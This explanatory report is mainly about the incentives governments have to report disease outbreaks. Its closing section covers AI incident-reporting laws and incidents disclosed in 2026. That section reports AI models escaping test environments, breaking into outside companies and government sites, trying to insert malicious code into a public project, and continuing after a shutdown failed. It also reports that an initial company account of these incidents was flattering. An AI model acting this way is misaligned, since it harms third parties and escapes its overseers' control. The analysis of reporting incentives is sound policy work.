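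On 14 January 2025 WHO announced nine suspected cases of Marburg, a close relative of Ebola, in Tanzania's north-western region of Kagera. Eight of them were fatal. Tanzania's health minister replied that samples had tested negative. On 20 January President Samia Suluhu Hassan, appearing with WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, confirmed a case in the region.

The denial lasted less than a week and may have been honest, since early samples can test negative when later ones test positive. The first known patient had fallen ill in early December, so most of the delay came before WHO heard anything, and slow detection in a remote district could account for it. The same president's government had also announced a Marburg outbreak in the same region in March 2023. Tanzania's behaviour has varied while its exposure to tourism losses has hardly changed, so that exposure cannot be the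 whole explanation.

### Why did Congo find Ebola so late in 2026?

By the time Uganda reported its first two patients, officials in Congo had recorded more than 200 suspected cases in Ituri, so the virus must have been spreading there for weeks. Concealment or weak surveillance could explain such a late discovery, but the other known facts point mainly to weak surveillance.

The rapid cartridge test that Congolese laboratories relied on in earlier epidemics detects the Zaire species of Ebola, the usual cause there, but not the Bundibugyo virus, so an infected patient could test negative. Years of armed conflict have also made it hard for health workers to reach parts of Ituri. Congo has reported more than a dozen Ebola outbreaks since 1976, including small, remote ones that would have been much easier to hide.

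Blaming fear of restrictions would require some sign that the national government knew about the epidemic and waited to report it, and the known chronology contains none. Tedros's praise for the government's frankness also suggests that it did not wait, although WHO depends on the government's cooperation and has reason to be polite.

Weak surveillance explains the delay better than fear of restrictions does, though the evidence is circumstantial. Fear could have contributed indirectly by making surveillance seem less worth paying for, as the economic models predict, but poverty and the war in the country's east are simpler explanations for its badly equipped clinics. The dates when clinics first sent samples and when the ministry received the results would provide a proper test.

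### Countries that went on reporting

Several countries reported outbreaks after they or a neighbour had faced restrictions, which suggests that restrictions do not strongly deter reporting. Peru reported plague in 1993 and 1994, soon after its losses over cholera. South Africa reported Omicron after facing restrictions over Beta. Kenya reported Ebola in October 2026, when Uganda had already been under a US entry ban for five months. Ge notes that East Asian governments told WHO about human cases of H5N1 bird flu soon after SARS, before the new duty to report became binding.

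These examples show that governments do not always stay silent when they expect restrictions. They are weaker evidence against the claim that fear of restrictions leads some governments to hide outbreaks or report them late. A country that reacted to its losses by hiding the next outbreak would not be among the examples. Some of these governments also had little choice but to report, because a big epidemic or a variant already found abroad could not stay secret. And a country that reported may still have done so later than it could have.

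### What informal surveillance has changed

Governments now have much less time to conceal an outbreak. Earlier studies cited by Bahk and colleagues found that WHO's outbreak news lagged behind informal reports by 16 days between 1996 and 2006, and that government sources lagged by 10 days between 1996 and 2009. In Bahk and colleagues' 2012 sample, the median lag was 1.26 days. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because they counted ministries' websites and social media accounts as official sources and covered only governments that publish online in languages their software could read.

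In the 2012 sample, the first official and informal reports contained the same information in 61% of outbreaks, so an official who waited for approval was often holding back facts that were already public. Official reports that did add something, such as laboratory results, typically came almost a week later, partly because it takes time to be sure of the facts.

A government's strongest remaining advantage is that it controls whether an outbreak is confirmed. Newspapers can report a cluster of deaths, but they can't test blood samples. In 2019, Tanzania left a rumour of an outbreak unresolved by withholding its test results. WHO may now publish information without a government's consent, but it has less to publish if the government doesn't share samples.

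Informal sources also miss many outbreaks. Bahk and colleagues found no informal report for 59 of 170 officially announced outbreaks. Those outbreaks became known because a government chose to announce them, and a government that expected punishment could have said nothing.

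## What could make reporting worth a country's while?

Most proposals for encouraging outbreak reports would either repay some of a reporting country's losses or discourage other governments from causing those losses. Others would reduce what a country gains by staying silent. Few of these ideas have been properly tried for human disease, but there is some experience to judge them by. The World Bank has run pandemic insurance, WHO has gained the power to publish outbreak news, and governments have long paid farmers for animals they order killed.

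### A fund for countries that report

In *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* (Think Global Health, October 2026), Robert Agyarko and nine co-authors proposed paying countries that report dangerous outbreaks. Governments, development banks and regional organisations would finance a fund or an insurance scheme that would pay out when WHO declared a PHEIC or a pandemic emergency. Each country would receive a fixed sum based on its income tier, with poorer countries getting more and high-income countries nothing.

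Paying fixed sums would be faster than calculating each country's losses. Working out how much Uganda lost to foreign travel bans, for example, would be slow and contentious, because some tourists would have stayed away anyway. Agyarko and colleagues think their fund could pay within days of the first reports, and that it could have paid Congo and Uganda in 2026. They compare it with schemes that compensate people who bear a private loss for the public's benefit, such as those for vaccine injuries. One Health Trust (2010) had already suggested financial help to offset trade losses. One of Agyarko's co-authors, Roojin Habibi, helped write the Stellenbosch statement on Article 43, so at least one advocate of reading that rule strictly also sees a need for money.

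### What the World Bank's insurance paid for

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) in 2016, after the West African Ebola epidemic showed how slowly emergency money arrived. The PEF could make cash grants, and from July 2017 it also had insurance worth up to $425 million. Investors bought $320 million of "pandemic bonds", which paid interest, but they would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak in poor countries met certain conditions. Contracts with insurance companies covered the other $105 million.

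The PEF's conditions for paying out were demanding. For COVID-19, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), at least 12 weeks had to have passed since the outbreak began, and cases had to be growing exponentially. The virus also had to have killed at least 250 people in the Bank's client countries, with 20 or more deaths in each of at least two countries. An outside firm reported in mid-April 2020 that the pandemic had met every condition. On 27 April, 118 days after China told WHO about the outbreak, the PEF allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. No country got more than $15 million. The last of the money arrived by the end of September.

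The insurance never paid for the Ebola epidemic that began in Congo in 2018. The $45 million payment required 250 deaths, including at least 20 in a second country. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) recounts that by July 2019 about 1,700 people had died in Congo but only a few in Uganda. Uganda's success in containing the virus therefore helped keep the money from Congo. The PEF's cash grants, which did not have these conditions, provided $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in Congo.

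Delay raises the cost of responding to an epidemic. Tacheva and colleagues cite WHO estimates that an effective response in West Africa in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month. The estimate rose to $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that.

Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the PEF "an embarrassing mistake". Others thought it worth repairing. Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* described it as an experiment to improve on, and Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing* noted that it had paid out more than the public money invested in it. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums and got a good return only because a pandemic happened to strike within three years. The Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

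In 2022, African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that insures governments against disasters, tried to fill the gap with a smaller scheme, launching epidemic insurance in Senegal. The insurance pays out automatically when agreed conditions are met, but PreventionWeb's *Scalable solutions in pandemic and epidemic risk finance* describes it as still small.

All this money was for fighting outbreaks. The PEF sent its Ebola grants to WHO and UNICEF, at the Congolese government's request, and paid nothing for lost exports or tourism. Newer sources also support health measures, including the Pandemic Fund and Gavi's First Response Fund, which the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Vaccines and Global Health* (2026) mentions among the resources for the current Ebola epidemic. Such money can still encourage reports, because, as the Center for Global Development's *The Next Pandemic* points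 out, declaring an outbreak creates an expectation that the government will respond, which a poor government may be unable to afford. But the PEF did not test whether compensation for restrictions would persuade a government to report, and its main lesson is about triggers.

### Would the new fund pay in time?

The new proposal avoids counting deaths, but WHO's emergency declarations have followed official reports at very different speeds.

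| Outbreak | Official report | Emergency declared | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, Guinea | March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | More than 4 months |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 50 weeks |
| COVID-19, China | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| Omicron, South Africa | 24 November 2021 | No new declaration | – |
| Ebola, Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 days |

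Uganda could have qualified almost immediately in 2026. Congo would have waited nearly a year in 2018–19, and it would have received nothing for an earlier outbreak in 2018 that health workers contained quickly. The PEF's cash grants did provide $11.4 million for that earlier outbreak. South Africa could not have expected a payment when it reported Omicron, unless the fund treated a new variant as a new emergency.

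Few states restricted travel over Ebola in 2014 or COVID-19 in 2020 until WHO declared an emergency, so the fund would often pay just as the losses began. That is a strong argument for using a declaration to trigger compensation, but the same trigger may be a poor way to encourage early reports. Suppose the fund pays 15 units. If a government reports an outbreak at once, doctors will probably contain it, and there is a 20% chance of an emergency. If the government waits two weeks, the chance rises to 60%. The expected payment is 3 for reporting promptly and 9 for waiting, so the fund gives the government a small extra reason to wait.

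The fund could correct this by cutting the payment for late reports, or by paying a smaller sum as soon as WHO confirmed an outbreak, whether or not it became an emergency. Either change would make the fund somewhat more complicated, because officials would have to establish when the government first knew, which is often unclear. According to Dalberg's *The next Ebola outbreak is predictable. Are we prepared?*, health workers in the Congolese city of Bunia began reporting unusual fevers in late April 2026, but it took weeks to identify the virus.

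Paying for every report would also invite false or exaggerated ones. Paying only after a declaration guards against this, because WHO must first judge that the event is serious enough. But a country that raises an honest false alarm then gets nothing, though its losses can be just as large. India lost around $2 billion over a limited outbreak of plague in 1994, and might well have received no payment under this rule.

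Affected governments now have reason to argue against a declaration. Money might also lead them to welcome one, which would help, but the fund's donors might press WHO to hold off.

### How much would be enough?

The PEF's largest grant to any country for COVID-19 was $15 million. Peru lost about $920 million in trade and tourism in 1991, roughly 60 times as much.

But a payment can change the decision without covering the whole loss. In the earlier example, where restrictions cost 100 and a secret had a 50% chance of coming out, concealment left the government better off by 10, so a payment of just over 10 would make reporting the better choice. If early medical help were worth nothing, the payment would have to exceed 40. For losses on Peru's scale, even the smaller payment, about a tenth of the loss, would be more than $90 million, six times the PEF's largest grant. PEF-sized payments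 would therefore matter mainly to small economies, or to governments already close to reporting.

Leaving out high-income countries saves money for the countries that need it most. Rich countries can also lose heavily, as Canada did during the 2003 SARS outbreak, but they usually have enough laboratories and journalists to make outbreaks hard to hide.

A payment to the finance ministry may also fail to reach the people who decide whether to pass news of an outbreak upwards. A Think Global Health article published during the negotiations over the 2024 amendments describes research from Brazil in which hospital managers reportedly suppressed doctors' reports of outbreaks in their hospitals, possibly to protect the hospitals' reputations.

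### Making restrictions harder to impose

If other governments restricted travel less, a reporting country would need less compensation. Publicity would be the easiest way to discourage restrictions. States that significantly restrict traffic must already send WHO their reasons. WHO could publish those reasons beside its own advice and list the restricting states that had sent none. Outsiders could then look for gaps, such as the CDC's failure to give traveller numbers when it argued that its staff could not cope without a ban.

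Publicity might sway voters. Ge cites research finding that public support for border closures falls when WHO advises against them. But Ge also cites a review by Worsnop and colleagues, which found that WHO's travel advice in past emergencies was unclear and inconsistent, and voters cannot hold ministers to unclear advice. Many states also fail to tell WHO which restrictions they have imposed. That problem is easier to solve, because governments announce most restrictions so that travellers know the rules. Rhymer and Speare compiled their list of Ebola restrictions largely from public websites, and a permanent team could keep such a list up to date.

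Peer review would go further by having other states question each restricting government, after an emergency, about its evidence, the alternatives it considered and why it kept its measures for so long. The compliance committee created by the 2024 amendments could hold such reviews, but it cannot punish anyone, and many of its members would have imposed similar restrictions. A review might shame a government into lifting a ban that was no longer needed, but only if it took place while the ban was in force.

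Countries harmed by trade or travel restrictions could sue more easily if other countries agreed in advance to binding arbitration. Neighbours that depend on one another's trade might have good reason to agree to this, but they would also need a much faster procedure than the WTO's.

General international law offers a harsher option. A state injured by another's breach may take proportionate countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards the offender until the offender complies. If Uganda tried this against the United States, it would have little leverage and a great deal of aid to lose. It would also be taking a legal risk, because Article 43 is vague and Uganda's retaliation would be unlawful if the original ban turned out to be lawful.

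States that impose restrictions beyond WHO's advice could instead be required to pay for the harm they cause, by contributing to the compensation fund for as long as the restrictions last. A minister could still impose a ban for political cover, but the continuing payments would give the finance ministry a reason to question it. This would turn the duty of support that Forman and Habibi derive from the Regulations into a financial obligation. It is also the remedy that governments are least likely to accept, since they rejected even a two-week deadline for withdrawing measures that WHO considered disproportionate.

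### Telling WHO in confidence

The Regulations already give a notifying country some confidentiality. Stronger confidentiality would let a government tell WHO about a suspected outbreak immediately, get help with testing, and keep the news private for a few days while laboratories identified the cause. India could have used those days in 1994, when confirmation of plague was still a week away.

With the numbers above, guaranteed confidentiality would make reporting the better choice if more than one reported outbreak in ten ended before other countries heard of it. That condition is not hard to meet, since many outbreaks stay small.

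Keeping a report secret would deny other countries the warning that reporting is meant to give them. If WHO had kept a report of Ebola in Ituri secret for a week before infected travellers reached Kampala, Ugandan hospitals would have treated them without knowing what to look for. WHO could reduce this danger by privately telling the health ministries of neighbouring countries, though each additional ministry would make a leak more likely. Outbreaks are also hard to keep secret for long, because informal reports now appear so quickly.

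A California court recently weighed the same considerations when a legal aid group sued to make the state disclose information about farms affected by an outbreak among dairy cattle. The group argued that disclosure would help protect dairy workers and inform researchers. According to Pandora Report's *Is the U.S. Ready for the Next Pandemic* (2026), the judge accepted that the public had an interest in the information but concluded that confidentiality would encourage farmers to report sick animals promptly. The state's acting chief veterinarian had warned of a "chilling effect" if farmers lost trust. This is an informed opinion from someone who depends on farmers' cooperation, but it doesn't measure how many farmers would stop reporting.

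### How WHO's power to publish changes the choice

WHO can also publish information that a government would rather hide. Ge's model shows how this could lead a government to report even if reporting only harms it.

Let *α*, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the affected country is tied to the major Western powers. Once those powers are certain that an outbreak is severe, they send help *m* = (1 + *α*)/*γ* and impose restrictions *b* = (1 − *α*)/*λ*, where *γ* and *λ* reflect how burdensome help and restrictions are for them. Closer ties therefore bring more help and fewer restrictions. The country loses 1 from the disease if the outbreak stays secret, and a total of (1 − *m*) + *b* if it becomes known. The table uses *γ* = 2 and *λ* = 1 as an illustration.

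| | Close partner, *α* = 0.8 | Isolated country, *α* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Help received, *m* | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Restrictions suffered, *b* | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Loss if the outbreak is known | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| Loss if it stays secret | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The close partner reports without prompting. The isolated country prefers to stay silent, but only if silence keeps the outbreak from becoming known. If it expects WHO to publish the news anyway, it will lose 1.35 whether or not it reports, and a little more from the embarrassment of being contradicted if it stays silent. It may as well report and have some say in how the world hears the news. WHO gets this cooperation without spending anything, which suits an organisation with few discretionary funds.

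The isolated country is nevertheless worse off than before, since it used to lose 1 and now loses 1.35. WHO's power makes silence less attractive but doesn't reduce the losses from reporting. Ge suggests that such countries accepted the reform because they wanted warnings about outbreaks elsewhere and had too much to lose by leaving WHO. The power also works only on outbreaks that WHO can detect for itself, and it doesn't encourage governments to look for disease.

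The rise in reports from politically distant countries after 2005 fits the model, and a breakdown by disease adds some support. Ge found a larger and clearer rise for diseases that WHO's travel guide treats as a risk to travellers than for other vaccine-preventable diseases, such as polio. Governments would expect the first group to bring more travel restrictions, so they would previously have had the most reason to hide those outbreaks.

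Quah, Jin and Hammer (2026) warn in *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News* that the page is an incomplete record because WHO selects which outbreaks to announce on it. That selection could distort the measure, because the count would rise if WHO became more willing to announce outbreaks in distant countries after 2005, even if their governments were no more open than before. Ge's check for signs of government cooperation reduces this concern but does not eliminate it.

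WHO could give governments a reason to report first by promising a few days of confidentiality to any government that reported an outbreak immediately, and warning that it would publish early if it learned of the outbreak from someone else. Governments would believe this only if WHO kept its promise even when other members demanded to know more, and published even when powerful governments objected.

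### What farmers and exporters get

Animal health has the most developed system for limiting the trade losses that follow a report. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) sets standards under which a country can divide its territory into zones. If foot-and-mouth disease breaks out in one region, the country can stop animals from leaving it, test herds elsewhere and ask importers to keep buying from the unaffected zones. The WTO's agreement on sanitary measures requires importers to recognise the concept of disease-free areas, but the exporter has to prove that an area qualifies. To avoid penalising disclosure, WOAH's code also advises countries not to ban poultry imports merely because the exporter has reported bird flu in wild birds.

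Exporters can enforce some of this. In 2012 the United States complained to the WTO about India, which banned poultry products from any country that reported certain kinds of bird flu, even if the outbreak was far from the farms producing the exports. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against India in 2015. The United States could wait three years for a ruling, but a small exporter with one main market might not survive that long.

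Farmers receive compensation for animals that officials order killed. In the United States, the agriculture department pays for poultry that is alive when the cull begins, but not for birds that the disease has already killed, which gives farmers a reason to report early. If bird flu kills a fifth of a flock's surviving birds each day, a farmer who delays the cull by three days will be paid for only about half the flock. A compensation fund for countries could also pay less when a report is late, whereas a fixed sum paid when an emergency is declared would reward late and early reports equally.

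Zoning and compensation give countries and farmers more reason to report, but it is much less certain that they have increased reporting, and the size of any effect is unknown. The scoping review by Talwar and colleagues found that farmers in many places still resist reporting. In the Netherlands, where farmers can claim compensation for culled animals, some were reluctant to report because they feared that others would blame them for the outbreak, according to Think Global Health. Compensation also rarely covers the income a farm loses while it stands empty. Comparing countries with and without such schemes would not show whether the schemes increase reporting, because countries that can afford to pay farmers usually also have more vets to find sick animals.

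Zoning would be useful for human outbreaks too. Governments could have restricted arrivals from Ituri and North Kivu but not the rest of Congo, and agreed in advance to drop restrictions on a country once WHO recognised the end of its outbreak. Uganda would then have come off every list on 27 August 2026. But people are harder to keep inside a zone than cattle. Travellers can leave an affected province by road and fly from somewhere else, as the cases that reached Kenya and Nigeria through Uganda suggest. Zones for people therefore need reliable travel histories, which a poor country with long land borders may be unable to provide.

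### What the Pandemic Agreement adds

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty separate from the Regulations, by resolution on 20 May 2025 (WHO, 2025). It is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens, and it then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Negotiators expected to present the annex to the Assembly in May 2026 but now aim to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*.

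Under the annex, countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating companies would share some of the resulting products. In a pandemic emergency, these manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests as they made them, including at least 10% of production as a donation. This arrangement responds to the complaint about southern Africa's late access to Omicron vaccines. It would do less to encourage reporting, because WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need. The country that reported the outbreak would have no stronger claim to them than an equally threatened country that had reported nothing.

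At talks in September 2026, states did not reach consensus on such basic points as what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

The Assembly also asked negotiators to take the first steps towards a financing mechanism for pandemic prevention, preparedness and response. Its purposes do not include repaying a country for lost visitors and exports, though governments could attach a compensation fund to it. The agreement gives WHO no new authority over travel restrictions, and a clause quoted by MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, expressly denies WHO any power to make countries "ban or accept travellers". Even after the agreement is ratified, a country facing restrictions for reporting an outbreak would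 have to rely on Article 43.

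## Who must report AI incidents, and what can reporting cost them?

Developers of the most powerful AI models must report some serious incidents to regulators in the European Union and California, but no treaty requires countries to report them to each other. An AI incident here is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or behaves dangerously outside its developer's control. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute disclosed such incidents. OpenAI has since faced official investigations and a lawsuit from California, though mainly over a hack that the victims might have made public anyway.

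### The reporting laws

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum fine for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
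| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
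| China's rules on cybersecurity incidents | Operators of computer networks | Serious cybersecurity incidents, with or without AI | 1 to 4 hours, depending on the operator | Internet regulators, police or the operator's supervising ministry | Set by the Cybersecurity Law |

The EU's code of practice replaces the Act's vague deadline with specific ones. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but is still bound by the Act. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only on 2 August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made their first disclosures of the summer.

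California's law, in force since January 2026, covers four kinds of incident. The first is tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) correctly reports that a loss of control must cause death or bodily injury to count, whereas Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* mistakenly includes loss of control that causes major property damage.

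A California report can be brief. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request, according to a bill summary by the law firm Sidley Austin. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that officials may pass it to the state legislature, the governor and the federal government. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027.

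The EU's fines can be much larger than California's. California can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report, but they face no fine under this law if they don't. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in revenue up to €600 million, or 3%. A developer that expected a report to lead to an expensive lawsuit would have little reason to fear California's fine but might well fear the EU's.

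Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws by the American think tank AEI. Congress has not created a general duty to report AI incidents. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules that require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. These rules cover Meta, but not privately held developers.

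China's rules set the shortest reporting deadlines, but they were written for network failures, data leaks and cyberattacks. Separate Chinese rules for generative AI services require providers to report illegal content. Neither set is aimed at a model that acts against its developer's instructions without damaging a network or producing banned material.

### The hack that California's law missed

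In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That is unsurprising given the law's wording, since nobody was reported hurt, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and breaking into another company is not the same as a model deceiving its own developer.

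Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had already disclosed more than the law required, and a stricter law would also have bound its rivals, so it had a commercial reason to want one, whatever its other motives.

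The EU's code might have covered the hack as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with both the code and SB 53, includes a part on reporting incidents to outside authorities. But the EU keeps such reports confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one.

### Do states owe one another reports?

There is no counterpart to the International Health Regulations for AI incidents. If an AI system helped cause a disease outbreak, the affected country would still have to notify WHO, because that duty applies whatever the cause. Within the EU, national authorities must pass on to the European Commission any reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. A government outside the EU that learns of a dangerous failure at one of its own companies can generally keep it to itself.

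The closest thing to an international system for reporting AI incidents is a voluntary framework for companies, which the G7 began and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, administers. Developers answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a question on whether a company uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. The answers describe a company's general practice and would not alert a foreign government to a particular incident.

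### Who disclosed what in 2026, and how soon

OpenAI made its first disclosure on 21 July, according to iTnews (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In the first week of August Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, according to a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

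The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident of its own on 4 August. AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took two. AISI found no harm from these actions.

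AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. Before publishing its report a week later, AISI told GitHub, the software platform involved, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI also admitted in the report that its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

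OpenAI was a little faster to disclose an incident. On 20 September, a research model got around the network restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and said that an automatic shutdown had failed and the run had continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

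Other incidents took months to become public. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its staff did not find the incident until August because their first search, of about 141,000 test-run records, had missed some runs with internet access. They then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Most of the delay came from poor detection, as it often does with outbreaks.

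In June an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, but according to TechSpot the authorities were not notified until September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that patient records were accessed. Unless OpenAI says when it noticed the incident, outsiders cannot know whether the company was slow to detect it or slow to report it.

Quick reports can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that account. The models had ignored considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. It said the first analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose quickly. The first account was also more flattering to Anthropic,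 so a regulator that reads only initial reports may underestimate how bad an incident was.

### Could they have stayed silent?

Anthropic probably could have kept its incidents secret, at least for a while. Two of the companies affected in its tests noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's September incident would have been even harder to detect from outside, since the model had only sent questions to a public chatbot.

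AISI would have found it harder to keep the incident secret, because people on GitHub had seen the suspicious code. But they might never have traced the code to a government test, because the agent had used fake identities and an anonymity network.

These voluntary disclosures are fairly good evidence that some organisations will report incidents that few outsiders could have discovered. But after the Hugging Face hack, reporters and officials were looking into OpenAI, which made being caught hiding something more damaging. Outside researchers were looking too. Transluce, an AI research group, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no sign that its systems were affected.

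On 16 September OpenAI published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models over the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework sets out what the company intends to disclose, but it is voluntary. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally. Nobody outside a company can count the incidents it chose not to publish, and the data on outbreaks have the same gap.

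### How to tell a disclosure loss from an incident loss

Suppose an incident costs a developer 40 to repair, whether or not anyone outside learns of it. If the developer reports it, a lawsuit costs another 50, bringing the total to 90. If the developer stays silent, there is a 60% chance that a victim discovers the incident. The developer then pays for the lawsuit anyway, plus 20 for having hidden the incident. Silence therefore costs 40 + 0.6 × 70 = 82 on average.

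In this invented example, disclosure costs the developer 8. The lawsuit costs 50, but the developer would probably have faced most of that cost without a report. If the chance of discovery were only 10%, silence would cost 47 and disclosure would cost 43. So the same lawsuit can be almost entirely a consequence of the incident or mostly a penalty for disclosure, depending on how likely the incident was to be discovered without a report.

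### What happened to OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). TechSpot reported that the US Senate had also opened an investigation.

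So California was suing over an incident that, according to the state, its own AI safety law had not required OpenAI to report. Only a small part of the harm to OpenAI looks like a penalty for disclosure, because Bonta's complaint is about the hack and the safeguards. The hack had also compromised accounts on four services, so the story would probably have emerged without OpenAI. Even so, a lawyer advising another developer might conclude that it was safer to disclose only what the law requires.

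The subpoena is harder to classify. The state's announcement describes an investigation of "incidents", in the plural, whereas the investigation announced in August concerned the Hugging Face hack. When Bonta served the subpoena, OpenAI had already published its six reports, and it had disclosed the September escape four days earlier. These voluntary disclosures may have given investigators more to ask about, which would be a real drawback of openness, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

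OpenAI also stopped work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The pause began five days before the public heard about the escape, which is strong evidence that the incident, rather than publicity, caused it. Research had already slowed in August, when OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*).

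OpenAI then had to pay for new safeguards. It now trains models without an internet connection and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the November account. A company that took the September escape seriously would have needed such safeguards even if it had told nobody about the escape.

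TechSpot also mentions an antitrust lawsuit against AI companies that autumn, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported slowing AI development. The plaintiffs objected to that apparent agreement among rivals, so the suit was not a penalty for reporting incidents, although the incidents had made the executives' argument more urgent.

### What happened to Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic is a useful comparison with OpenAI because it disclosed break-ins at real organisations only nine days later. In one, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Yet there is no sign that California has sued Anthropic over its incidents, which suggests that disclosure alone does not bring lawsuits. The scale of the Hugging Face hack may explain the difference, or Anthropic may be under an investigation that is not yet public.

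Anthropic did move about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and pause non-essential training, 千龙网 reported. Like OpenAI's pause, these disruptions came mostly from fixing the problem. Publicity may have made the response larger, but nobody has published the evidence needed to check.

AISI's disclosure covered other organisations' products as well as its own mistakes. It put Anthropic's model in the headlines for conduct that Anthropic had neither arranged nor reported. A developer that lets outsiders test its models gives up some control over what becomes public, and if it dislikes the result, it could refuse to let them test the next model.

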